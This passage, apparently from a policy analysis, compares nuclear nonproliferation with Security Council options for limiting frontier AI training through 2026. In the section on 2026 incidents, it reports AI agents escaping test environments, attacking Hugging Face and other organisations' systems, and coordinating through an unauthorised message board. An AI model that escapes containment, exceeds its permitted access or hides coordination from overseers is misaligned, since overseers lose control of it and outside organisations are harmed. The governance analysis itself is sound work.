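American protection is the best-supported rival explanation for why so few states have built a bomb. Bell (2023) credits the United States with persuading or coercing West Germany, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan out of their programmes. Miller, quoted in The Dish's *Our War Against Nuclear War* (2014), says that India, Japan, Taiwan and Australia all moved towards a bomb after China's first test in 1964, and that American efforts were important in stopping all of them except India. A chapter in Bekaj and Wallensteen's book concludes that West Germany joined the NPT partly because the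 United States offered incentives as well as penalties.

Recent South Korean data complicate this explanation. Kim and Jeong (2025), in *Preventive Nuclearization*, analysed a 2023 poll in which 90% of respondents believed that the United States would respond militarily to a North Korean nuclear attack. If American protection reduced the desire for a bomb, those who trusted it most should have been the least supportive of one, but the data did not show this. Support for a bomb was correlated with pessimism about the future, especially a belief that American power was declining and that relations with the North would get worse. An alliance may therefore have to look durable, as well as strong, to keep a state from wanting its own weapons. The study measured attitudes at a single time, so it cannot show that pessimism caused the support.

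Supply controls explain some of the restraint among states that have neither an alliance nor their own nuclear industry. Fear of attack may explain more, since Israel has bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria and, with the United States, nuclear sites in Iran. A government considering a secret programme today would probably worry more about air strikes than about a Security Council vote. But governments could also conclude from the strikes that only states with a finished bomb are safe.

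The simplest explanation for why states that already have nuclear weapons don't test them is that they no longer need to. The United States carried out more than 1,000 tests before it stopped in 1992. It now checks its weapons with supercomputers, powerful lasers and subcritical experiments, and compares the results with its old test data. Experts interviewed for Defense News agreed that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would do the same and could use them to catch up (Losey 2025, *Experts*). On this view, the American moratorium protects an advantage and would probably have lasted without a Council resolution.

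Simulation is much less useful to a state that has few past tests to check it against. India and North Korea would both learn more from a new test than the United States would, so they are less likely to be holding back because they have no technical need to test, and more likely to be doing so because they fear penalties. The penalty North Korea fears may be China's anger rather than another Council resolution, which Russia would probably veto.

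A state can also build a simple bomb without testing it. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without testing the design first, and South Africa completed its six bombs without an acknowledged test. Bell describes American deals to keep the arsenals of Israel, South Africa and Pakistan out of public view. If the Council and national governments penalize only open tests, they give a new nuclear state a good reason to build its weapons quietly. The small number of tests since 1998 is therefore better evidence that states avoid testing than that they avoid building bombs.

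## 2023 to 2026: frontier AI before the Security Council

The Security Council has held formal meetings on artificial intelligence since July 2023. By early December 2026 it had adopted no resolution on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) and had not determined that such systems threaten the peace. No binding international agreement limits their development either, so a government does not violate one by letting a company train a more powerful model, much as India's 1974 underground test violated no treaty against such tests.

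### The first three meetings

Britain called the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, eight months after the release of ChatGPT. The United Nations' *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence* reports that Secretary-General António Guterres warned that AI could be a defining moment for disinformation and hate speech. He also welcomed calls for a new UN body, with the IAEA as one possible model. According to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, China said AI should not become a "runaway horse", and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people. Russia doubted that anyone yet knew enough about the risks to bring them to the Council. The meeting produced no agreed text.

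The United States called the second meeting, on AI in armed conflict, in December 2024, and the Council again adopted nothing. The United Nations' *Security Council Debates Use of Artificial Intelligence in Conflicts* records that Secretary of State Antony Blinken asked states to condemn malicious uses of AI and said his country was working to "mobilize a collective response". Russia warned against Western-led rules. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told members there was no evidence that current AI posed an existential risk. France suggested that the Council consider AI's role in monitoring its sanctions, nine months after Russia had vetoed the renewal of the panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea.

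Members also met informally. Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) mentions an "Arria-formula" meeting on AI and hate speech that Albania and the United Arab Emirates organised in December 2023. Any member can arrange a meeting of this type, but it cannot take decisions.

On 24 September 2025, South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, chaired the third formal meeting, which covered AI and international security in general. According to the United Nations' transcript of the debate, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), Guterres repeated his call for a treaty against weapons that select and attack targets without human control. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who led an international report on AI safety, said that some systems could surpass most people at most mental tasks in five to ten years, and that nobody knew how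 to make such systems reliably follow instructions. He added that countries that do not trust each other can only make agreements they can verify, so verification methods for AI would have to improve, as they had for nuclear weapons.

The American position had changed since Blinken's meeting. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, called existential risk from AI an "ideological fixation", according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. Members disagreed about whether rules should be global or national (CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*), and this meeting also ended without a text.

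On 31 December 2025, four Council members, Denmark, France, Greece and Slovenia, issued a joint statement. They promised to keep following what AI meant for the Council's work but took no position on how to govern it. The Stimson Center attributes the careful wording to disagreement over whether the Council should have any role in governing AI. The statement committed only those four governments, so it carried less weight than even a press statement by the whole Council.

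### The incidents of 2026

Before France called the next meeting, AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had broken into outside organisations' computer systems. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from the closed environments where the company was testing them and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. The UN's scientific panel on AI found that the agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reported the panel's conclusion that the episode gave no assurance that people could reliably keep such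 agents under control.

OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also been involved in an incident in May at RubyGems, which distributes code for the Ruby programming language. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models had reached other organisations' real systems during similar tests.

On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that in June an OpenAI agent had got into a government website holding statistics on Medicare, the national health system, and opened public and non-public files (The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*). This was the most clearly international of these incidents, because an American company's system had entered a foreign government's website.

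### What the briefers asked for in September 2026

On 23 September 2026, the Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The four briefers were Bengio, by then co-chair of the UN panel, and the chief executives of OpenAI (Sam Altman), Anthropic (Dario Amodei) and Hugging Face (Clément Delangue). Global Times' *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* reported that the two Chinese developers were also expected to speak, but accounts of the meeting do not list them.

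Bengio told members that the agents "took actions that would be crimes if committed by a human". His main worries were catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he asked for a common definition of an AI incident, a shared system for reporting incidents, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. He also called for licensing of frontier AI. Bengio said companies had chosen to race and could slow down if they wanted to, although they often say that competition prevents it.

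Altman said companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they could align it with human intentions, monitor it and keep it safe. He asked for common standards for measuring models' capabilities and risks, a fast system for reporting incidents, and secure channels for sharing newly found vulnerabilities. If governments enforced the evidence requirement, it would directly limit frontier development, but he presented it as the companies' responsibility.

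Amodei, speaking by video, said that misuse and loss of control were grave enough to concern the Council as well as economics and technology ministries. He proposed:

- narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons;
- ways for states to assess frontier models and verify that others are keeping their commitments;
- common tests for dangerous capabilities and loss of control, with a system for notifying other countries of serious incidents.

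The ban would probably be the easiest to negotiate, because it would add least to existing law. A 1972 treaty already prohibits biological weapons, and in Resolution 1540 the Council ordered every state to keep them from non-state actors. Verification would be harder, because a state would have to let outsiders examine models that it or its companies regard as valuable secrets.

Delangue worried less about powerful AI itself than about a few companies and countries controlling it. He wanted companies to respond to incidents by sharing full records of what their agents had done, and he argued for open-source models, which anyone can download and run. He said his company had used a Chinese model to defend itself because comparable American tools had more restrictions. He also warned against basing decisions on fear and science-fiction imagery.

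All four therefore wanted better reporting of incidents, and Bengio went furthest by asking for licences. The companies had an interest in common standards, which would also apply to their competitors. Bengio acknowledged that many people suspected the companies' warnings were a marketing stunt, but replied that independent experts had confirmed the agents' behaviour. The Hugging Face attack supports him, since the victim had documented it too.

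### Where the permanent members stood

France argued that AI was a matter for the Council because it makes knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses easier to obtain, including knowledge that could be used for cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, who chaired the meeting, compared the present to the start of the atomic age and said that countries must now regulate AI as they had the atom. He wanted them to write common rules within the UN framework. A European diplomat speaking to Reuters asked whether algorithms reacting to one another might one day start a war (Newsit's *Οι επικεφαλής του AI ενημερώνουν τον ΟΗΕ* (2026)).

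Britain agreed that governments had to act. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ed Miliband said they could not "outsource to private companies the first duty of government", which is to protect people. He called for rigorous testing of frontier models, more government access to information about what companies are doing, and stronger defences against misuse, but he did not propose a treaty or a Council resolution. He said Britain was working towards a single set of global principles and standards and would put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027.

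The United States rejected global rules. Kratsios said that rapid progress was no reason to pause development or to "constrain it with new global governance structures", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. He said the United States would talk to other countries and share good practice, but each should regulate for its own people. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* reports that he also cited his government's existing work, including testing new models with the leading companies and coordinating the repair of software vulnerabilities. The day before, President Trump had told the General Assembly that he would encourage AI rather than rein it in.

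China's ambassador, Fu Cong, supported a global framework with the UN as the main channel. He asked for better regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders, and said that humans must still make the final decisions on military uses. But in Xinhua's longer account, much of his speech concerned access to technology. He criticised exclusive groups of countries, apparently meaning the United States and its partners, and defended every state's right to choose its own AI products. He also promoted the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body in Shanghai that China had proposed.

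Russia's deputy ambassador, Alexander Lepkin, said that reducing the risks meant first of all keeping AI under human control, but that each state should decide on its own controls. He said international dialogue had to be between governments, inclusive and based on consensus, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. By asking for consensus, Russia was in effect asking for a veto in those talks like the one it has in the Council.

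The United States and China disagreed about global governance in principle, but neither asked the Council to limit frontier development. China's support for the UN may not extend to the Council's binding powers. In a November debate on settling disputes in an age of rapid technological change, Fu warned against stretching the idea of national security too far and against technological barriers, the Egyptian site El Balad reported. A government with that view would probably be wary of treating AI development itself as a threat to the peace.

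### The commitments in force by December 2026

RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ* reported that the September meeting produced no international agreement and no common limit on the pace of AI development. The existing commitments come from outside the Council.

| Commitment | Legal force | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord with companies, September 2026 | Voluntary | Internal safety teams and outside auditors |
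| US–China arrangement on AI incidents, September 2026 | No sign that it is a treaty | Concerns warnings about serious incidents |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Can bind only states that ratify it | Protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law |
| UN scientific panel, 2025 | None | Assesses the evidence |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, 2025 | None | Brings governments and others together for talks |

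President Trump and the companies signed the White House accord on 29 September, six days after the Council meeting. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes it as a set of voluntary commitments. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The accord could make the companies more careful, but it places no obligation on other countries' developers.

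The US arrangement with China is narrower. Before Trump received Xi Jinping at the White House on 24 September, the two governments had discussed notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. The Center on International Cooperation called the result a "narrow US–China deal on AI incidents". At the meeting, Xi said both countries were responsible for keeping AI under human control (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*, 2026). Notification might prevent a dangerous misunderstanding after an accident, but it would not stop either country from training a more capable model.

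The only treaty in the table comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, whose members negotiated it with other countries, including the United States. At the Security Council's 2024 meeting on AI, Britain called it the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The treaty largely exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It also excludes national defence and lets states exempt work that protects their national security. Much of the training of a frontier model would therefore fall outside the treaty, even in a country that had ratified it.

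The General Assembly created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue in August 2025 through Resolution 79/325, which is not binding (BISI, *AI Governance Discussions in the UNGA*). In its first findings, the panel reported that AI capabilities are advancing faster than anyone can measure or govern them, and that only a handful of actors have trained frontier models (United Nations, *Preliminary Report*, 2026). The second finding suggests that a limit on development would need to cover only a few companies, though most of the leading ones are in the two countries that would lose the most from a limit.

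Domestic law can bind developers more firmly. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable models in its market to assess and reduce serious risks, but the Act is the EU's own law and does not cap what they may build. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, the EU has postponed the Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months, while the United States has preferred a voluntary approach.

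The Council has dealt with AI mostly as part of other subjects. On 11 September 2026, at a meeting on terrorism, members were due to adopt a presidential statement after reportedly tense talks over its wording on technology (Global Issues, *Security Council LIVE*, 2026). In October they debated new technologies and security at sea. Neither subject required them to decide whether frontier development is itself a danger to peace. When the Council ordered North Korea to disarm in 2006, it could tell the country to follow the NPT's existing rules. No treaty covers frontier AI, so somebody would have to write the rules before the Council could give a similar order.

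## Whether the Council could act against AI developers outside an agreement

The Security Council already has the legal power to order a state to stop a company from training an AI model, and to impose sanctions if the state refuses. It would probably use that power only against a state that no permanent member wanted to protect. Most frontier developers are in the United States and China, and either country could veto such an order. No international agreement yet limits frontier development, so the question would arise only if states made one and a state with a capable developer stayed out.

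### What a threat finding on AI would need

The Council must make a finding under Article 39 of the UN Charter, most likely of a threat to the peace, before it can impose sanctions or authorise force over AI. The Charter sets no standard of proof, so in practice the Council can find a threat whenever nine members vote for the finding and no permanent member votes against it. In 1995 the appeals chamber of the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia said that the Council had wide discretion but had to stay within the Charter's purposes and principles, though no court routinely reviews its findings.

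The Council can act against conduct that breaks no treaty. In 1992, acting under Chapter VII, it ordered Libya to meet demands to surrender two men suspected of bombing an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. Libya replied that a 1971 treaty on attacks against aircraft let it try them at home. The International Court of Justice refused to protect Libya from the order while the case was pending, because obligations under the UN Charter prevail over those under other treaties. In 2014 the Council called the Ebola outbreak in Africa a threat to peace and security, although nobody had caused it by breaking a rule. So a government could not defeat a finding that AI development threatened peace by saying it had never signed the AI agreement.

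Council members would still have to say what the danger was. They could cite AI agents that break into other countries' systems, as happened in 2026, or the help a model might give people making biological weapons. They could also argue that a government that feared a rival's model might attack the data centre. That argument would work even for members who doubt that AI itself is very dangerous.

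Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found broad agreement among Council members that AI is a potential threat to international peace and security "if misused". Training a model is not misuse, so a finding that development alone is such a threat would go beyond what members now agree on.

The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict* calls the implications of AI for Article 39 "underdeveloped". It argues that states designed the Council to deal with identifiable actors and attributable conduct, whereas AI-enabled conflict often involves private companies and systems that outsiders cannot easily observe. This difficulty is serious after a cyberattack but less so for a large training run, because a data centre has an address, an owner and an electricity supply.

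Under Article 39, the Council can also find that a situation threatens the peace without deciding who is at fault or proving that a state is legally responsible. By contrast, Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) explains that blaming a state for a cyberattack requires evidence of a link, such as control, funding or at least knowing tolerance.

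Deciding when to act would be harder. Security Council Report notes that the dangers of a new technology may become fully visible only once it is widely used, when they are harder to contain. The Council made its 2006 finding on North Korea after an explosion. A finding made before a training run would rest on a forecast of what the model could do, which even its developers cannot predict reliably.

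### How an order would reach a company

The Charter binds states, so the Council cannot impose a legal duty directly on a company. It can put a company on a sanctions list, as it did with North Korean trading firms, but the listing takes effect only when governments freeze the company's assets and their banks stop dealing with it. To stop a training run, the Council would have to order the developer's home state to prevent it and other states to withhold what the developer needs.

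The cooperation of a developer's home state might not be enough to stop its work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) describes a company in one country that employs someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. An order addressed only to the company's home state would leave the chips running. The Council would need to tell every state to prevent the work within its territory, including the rental of computing power for it over the internet.

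A company could fight the order in national or regional courts. In 2008 the European Union's highest court struck down an EU regulation that carried out a UN asset freeze on Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, because he had no proper chance to answer the evidence against him. A large AI company would have better lawyers than most people on sanctions lists and a strong interest in delaying the order.

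### Measures against one state, or a rule for all

The Council could respond to a single case, as it did with North Korea, or order every state to control AI development. The second option would follow the model of Resolution 1540, which the Council adopted in 2004 to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state actors.

Measures against one state are easier to write because the Council can identify a particular developer and data centre, ban specific exports and require regular reports. But the Council has to know about the project first, and each new case needs another vote. That state may also complain of discrimination, as Pakistan did when the Council condemned its tests in 1998.

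A general rule would apply before anyone had found a secret project. In *New technologies and AI*, Punzi (2024) proposes extending Resolution 1540 to cover the effect of AI on weapons of mass destruction. She argues that the resolution leaves out dual-use AI, which has both peaceful and harmful uses, because its provisions concern technology intended for such weapons. That reading may be too narrow, because the duty to control "related materials" covers technology that could be used to make the weapons, if it appears in a relevant treaty or on a control list. A government could therefore already put some AI models on its own list.

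However, Resolution 1540 would be a poor template for a limit on training. It covers only those who act without a state's lawful authority, so a resolution modelled on it would exclude government laboratories and developers with a government licence. The Council would have to drop that restriction and tell states to prevent all training above the limit, including their own.

It would also need a way to update the limit. The Council could require states to follow whatever limits the agreement's technical body sets, much as it ordered North Korea to follow the rules for NPT members. That would be practical, but states outside the agreement would have to obey future rules they had no part in writing. India and Pakistan objected to Resolution 1540 partly on those grounds, even though it did not restrict their own weapons programmes.

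The Council could combine the two routes by first adopting a general rule. A state that then allowed a prohibited run would be in breach of the Charter, and the Council could impose sanctions on it. But the permanent members would have to accept the rule for themselves or openly exempt themselves.

### A prohibited run in a state with no protector

Suppose the agreement prohibits training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> (a trillion trillion) arithmetic operations, the limit that Scher and colleagues propose. A company in a state outside the agreement plans a run ten times that size. It buys computing capacity equal to 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost about $310 million at 2025 prices. If the chips work together as efficiently as Scher and colleagues assume for a small cluster, the run will take about 12 days.

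The member states' intelligence agencies would probably notice the project during construction, from chip shipments, building work and electricity demand. AI has no equivalent of the IAEA to report the case, so a government would take its evidence to the Council under Article 35 of the Charter, which lets any UN member do so. Other governments might doubt the evidence, particularly after the false American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003.

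The Council would then vote on whether to hold a meeting, which needs nine votes and which no member can veto. It would probably begin by asking the state, in a statement or a mild resolution, to explain the project and admit inspectors. That would commit members to little and give the state a chance to back down without embarrassment.

If the state refused, the Council could find a threat to the peace and order the state to prevent the run. Under Article 41 it could also ban sales of advanced chips to the state, stop foreign companies from renting computing power to the developer, and freeze the developer's assets. The United States and China would have a selfish reason to agree, since neither wants another competitor. Russia might ask for concessions, but by assumption it would not use its veto to protect this state.

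The success of the sanctions would depend largely on when they began. If the chips had not yet arrived, the ban could stop the project, because very few countries could supply replacements. If the chips were already in the data centre, the training run could continue without further imports. A government that depended on foreign trade might still stop the developer, but one as isolated as North Korea probably would not.

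Once the training run finished, the Council could order the state to delete the model, but inspectors could not be sure that they had found every copy. The Council might authorise a strike on the data centre under Article 42. This would destroy the chips and prevent further training there, but it would not destroy copies stored elsewhere.

### The same run in a protected ally

If the state is a close ally of a permanent member, the first steps are the same. The evidence reaches the Council, and nine members can insist on a meeting. The permanent member then decides what it will accept in the draft resolution.

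A permanent member protecting an ally would probably try to weaken the draft resolution before using its veto. Russia's opposition to sanctions helped to limit the Council to condemnation and demands in 1998, and the United States accepted a resolution on Israel in 1981 that asked for inspections but imposed no penalties. An equivalent resolution on AI might call on the ally to be open about its project but include no provisions on chips. If the sponsors insisted on sanctions, the permanent member could veto them. It would then have to explain its veto in the General Assembly, which would be embarrassing but would not stop the training run.

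A permanent member that protected an ally from Council action might still press that ally in private. The United States persuaded South Korea to give up a plutonium plant in the 1970s by threatening its loans and the alliance. It would have at least as much influence over an ally that needed American-designed chips. Whether it used that influence would depend on whether it feared the model more than it valued the relationship, and it might want a share in the results.

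### The same run in the United States or China

The Council could meet to discuss AI developers outside an agreement, but it could not order any action, because the United States or China could veto sanctions against itself. Either could also block a statement. After a veto, the General Assembly could recommend that states restrict trade, but it could not require them to.

Other countries would have to act on their own, and few would dare to. The Netherlands and Taiwan have important parts of the chip supply chain, but both depend on the United States for their security and would be unlikely to use that leverage against it. The United States has more leverage over China and has restricted exports of advanced chips there since October 2022, without asking the Council.

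A refusal by either country would also threaten the agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Few American leaders would accept that, and Chinese leaders would reason similarly if the United States refused. An agreement missing either country would leave out developers it most needed to restrain, and the Council could not bring them in.

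### How training differs from a nuclear test

Some features of AI make outside pressure easier than it was for nuclear weapons, and others make it much harder.

| | Nuclear test | AI training run |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Shakes the ground and may release radioactive material | Gives off no unique signal; outsiders look for chips, buildings and electricity use |
| Chokepoints | Between 6 and 59 manufacturers of each controlled dual-use product | One to three companies at many stages of chip production |
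| Civilian value | Almost none | Very high, because the same chips run ordinary AI services |
| Speed | Years of preparation | Months to build a data centre, then days or months to train |
| Copying | Each bomb needs its own plutonium or enriched uranium | Anyone who has the model's files can copy them |

Larger computing sites are easier to detect. According to Scher and colleagues, a site with capacity equivalent to 100,000 H100 chips is hard to hide, and intelligence agencies can probably find one equivalent to 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips, and think those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Finding a site also does not reveal whether its chips are training a new model or answering questions with an existing one. Telling the two apart reliably would probably require inspectors inside or monitoring devices on the chips, and secure versions of those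 devices might take two to five years to develop.

The best argument for sanctions is that a few companies control the supply of AI chips. The figures in the table come from *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024, posted online in July 2025). Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. The Council never had comparable leverage over North Korea, which could find buyers for its coal and mine its own uranium. Belfield adds that developers cannot stockpile chips for long, because new generations soon make the old ones uncompetitive.

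This advantage may shrink. China is building its own chip industry, and export bans give it a reason to hurry. Smuggling is another risk, although Belfield judged this risk small in 2024.

AI's high civilian value makes sanctions more painful, which could help them work, but it also makes governments reluctant to impose them. The target could say, with some justification, that the Council was denying it medical research and economic growth. But the Council could limit a ban to state-of-the-art AI chips, which Belfield estimates are only about one in 400,000 chips, and exclude those used in phones, cars and ordinary computers.

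Sanctions on a nuclear state can still limit how many bombs it makes, because every warhead needs more material. An AI developer that has trained a model can copy it at almost no cost and sell or publish it, and thieves may steal it. Running many copies still takes chips, so sanctions could limit how widely the developer used the model, but they could not undo the spread of the knowledge.

### Eleven years of sanctions against the pace of AI

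The Council imposed its first sanctions on North Korea in October 2006 and its last in December 2017, just over 11 years later. By Belfield's figures, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 10,000 times as much computation to train as GPT-2 had four years earlier.

The methods are also improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of about 177,000 in 11 years, and training that takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations today would need about an hour and a half on a single H100 chip. The trend may not last that long, but after five years of it, a cluster of 16 such chips could do the same training in three days, and a cluster that size is too small to be monitored under Scher and colleagues' draft agreement.

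So a limit on computation alone would gradually stop working, however well the Council enforced it. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to restrict research into better training methods, but this restriction would be far harder to verify than a ban on selling chips. A Council order to stop researchers from sharing an idea would also have almost no precedent.

Single decisions could also come too late. The Council took roughly two to three months to respond to each of North Korea's nuclear tests in 2016, and the run in the example would be over in 12 days. The Council's realistic chance to act is during construction of the data centre, which takes longer. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reports that the fastest construction of a frontier facility so far took around four months, and that the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale one would take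 12 months.

The Council could save time by agreeing on the penalty in advance, as it did with the snapback procedure for Iran. A similar resolution on AI could stop chip sales to any state as soon as a technical body reported a prohibited training run, unless the Council decided otherwise. A permanent member could then no longer shield an ally by vetoing the penalty. But the permanent members would have to accept the procedure first, and they would probably insist that it did not apply to them. The dispute over Iran also shows that a state can deny that an automatic penalty took effect.

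### How published proposals treat outsiders

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American organisation that expects artificial superintelligence, AI far better than humans at all mental tasks, to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published a draft agreement for MIRI that is harsher towards outsiders than two other recent proposals. The United States and China would be its first members and run it together, and each could veto the decisions of its technical body.

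Members would start by denying non-members the hardware. Only members could own or operate chips that might lead to superintelligence without supervision. They would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to non-members, who would need authorisation to get other advanced chips. Non-members could still rent computing power in monitored data centres, although Scher and colleagues suggest that members could end that too.

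The draft would also encourage members to spy on AI projects in non-member states and require them not to obstruct one another's efforts to stop such projects. It would treat any unauthorized training run above the limit as an attempt to build superintelligence. This assumption is very broad, since DeepSeek's V3 model caused no destruction even though the Chinese company trained it with about three times the permitted amount of computing power.

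If members had credible evidence of such an attempt, they could take what the draft calls "Protective Actions". Except in an emergency, they would first try measures such as trade sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. If those failed, they could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its hardware. The member that acted would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. The Council would have only a small role, since members could act without its approval.

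That part of the draft has a weak legal basis. Scher and colleagues rely on Article 51 of the Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments and lawyers accept a right to strike first when an attack is imminent, but training a model is not an armed attack, and its effects may be uncertain and years away. Members could promise not to treat one another's strikes as aggression, but they could not give up the rights of a state that had not joined, and the Charter would prevail over their agreement.

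A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and it could still be attacked afterwards. In support, Scher and colleagues cite the Council's Resolution 1718, which imposed sanctions on North Korea after it had announced its withdrawal from the NPT. The precedent supports part of their case, because leaving a treaty did not protect North Korea. But the Council, not the treaty's members, imposed those sanctions, and China and Russia made sure that the resolution covered only measures short of force. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the consequences did not stop North Korea's programme.

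MIRI's *Summary* describes a gentler start. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacks on critical infrastructure, then share information, test ways of verifying limits, and negotiate the agreement. Other countries would join later, and members would try to persuade the holdouts.

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would rely on trade restrictions alone. An international AI agency would set safety standards and check whether countries met them. Members would refuse to export large quantities of the best chips to any country the agency had not found compliant. A country that later met the standards could buy chips again. This export rule resembles the NPT's restriction on nuclear suppliers.

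Belfield proposes to build the system in four stages. Governments would first give each chip an identity number and record its owner. This could begin with reports from only six companies. They would then audit the records. Next, they would require security features in the chips, possibly including one that makes a chip stop working unless it regularly receives a new authorisation code. They would cut off countries outside the system only after completing these three stages. The authorisation code could be especially valuable because, by withholding it, suppliers could disable chips that a state had already bought, which an ordinary export ban cannot do.

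The main purpose is to prevent "compute havens", countries that attract developers by having no rules. Belfield thinks governments with strict rules would refuse to supply a country that undercut them. This is plausible for a small country with few allies, but less certain for a rich customer such as Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates, which he says might resent the restrictions.

In his July 2026 paper, Finke is more concerned with how non-members would affect the agreement itself. He assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed and that some weaker states have not. He expects members to press the others to join, but cautiously assumes that members cannot reliably stop a non-member from acquiring computing power. If a non-member began to catch up, members might need to leave the agreement to stay ahead. He therefore recommends a withdrawal clause with four months' notice,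 matching the fastest construction time, but would omit the clause if there were no such non-member.

Finke's four-month notice period would be dangerous in the MIRI draft, because a member could leave and resume training before the others had time to respond. The MIRI draft's 12 months would be just as awkward for Finke's members, who might still be bound by the limits while an outsider built a data centre. The right notice period therefore depends on how well members can control outsiders, which nobody has yet tested.

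### Acting without the Council

A coalition of chip suppliers would avoid the veto and could act faster. Belfield thinks five suppliers would be enough: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Taiwan is a particular problem for the Council because it is not a UN member, so Article 25 does not bind it directly. It could join a coalition more easily. It already allows IAEA inspections through an arrangement with the United States, although it is not a party to the NPT.

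The Nuclear Suppliers Group is an encouraging precedent, because it has coordinated nuclear export controls for about half a century without a Council vote. But Pakistan still obtained enrichment technology, and the group later made an exception for India when the United States wanted one. A coalition controlling chip exports would be tempted to make similar exceptions whenever an important ally asked to buy.

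The veto might matter less if the United States and China both joined the agreement. Under the MIRI draft, each would promise not to obstruct reasonable measures against outsiders, and a veto to protect an outside ally would arguably break that promise. The veto would still be valid in the Council, but using it would endanger an agreement that the country presumably valued, so the country might be less willing to do so.

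Rivalry between the United States and China makes such an agreement hard to reach. American chip controls aim mainly to hold China back, and China has little reason to help enforce a system built on them. Belfield therefore thinks an agency of American allies, without China, is more likely. Such a coalition might restrain smaller countries but would leave China free to supply them. Supporters of an agreement can reply that the United States and the Soviet Union were also bitter rivals when they negotiated the NPT. They cooperated because both wanted fewer nuclear states, and the United States and China may come to feel the same way about AI.

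Military enforcement would be the most dangerous part of any coalition's work. The target might retaliate or move its project underground, and an attack on a nuclear-armed state could start a nuclear war. Scher and colleagues treat strikes as a last resort and cite the attacks on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent. But Iran responded by suspending cooperation with inspectors, who have since been unable to verify where its most highly enriched uranium is. An attack on a data centre could similarly leave outsiders knowing less about the programme, and copies of the model's files could survive elsewhere.

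Other methods might make force less necessary. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) distinguishes enforcement that prevents a violation, such as chip licences and built-in limits on computation, from enforcement that follows one, such as fines and the seizure of chips. The Council has mostly punished states after the event. Prevention deserves more of the effort with AI, because a penalty cannot undo training that has already taken place.

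Legitimacy is harder to secure outside the Council. A few rich countries would decide who could have a technology that nearly everyone wants, and poorer ones would recall India's complaint about the privileged nuclear powers. The comparison is not exact, because Belfield's system would be open to any country that met the standards, whereas the NPT limited nuclear-weapon status to states that had tested before 1967. The MIRI draft would apply the same training limits to everyone, including the United States and China, but those two countries would control the rules, and a state that distrusted both would have no one to appeal to.

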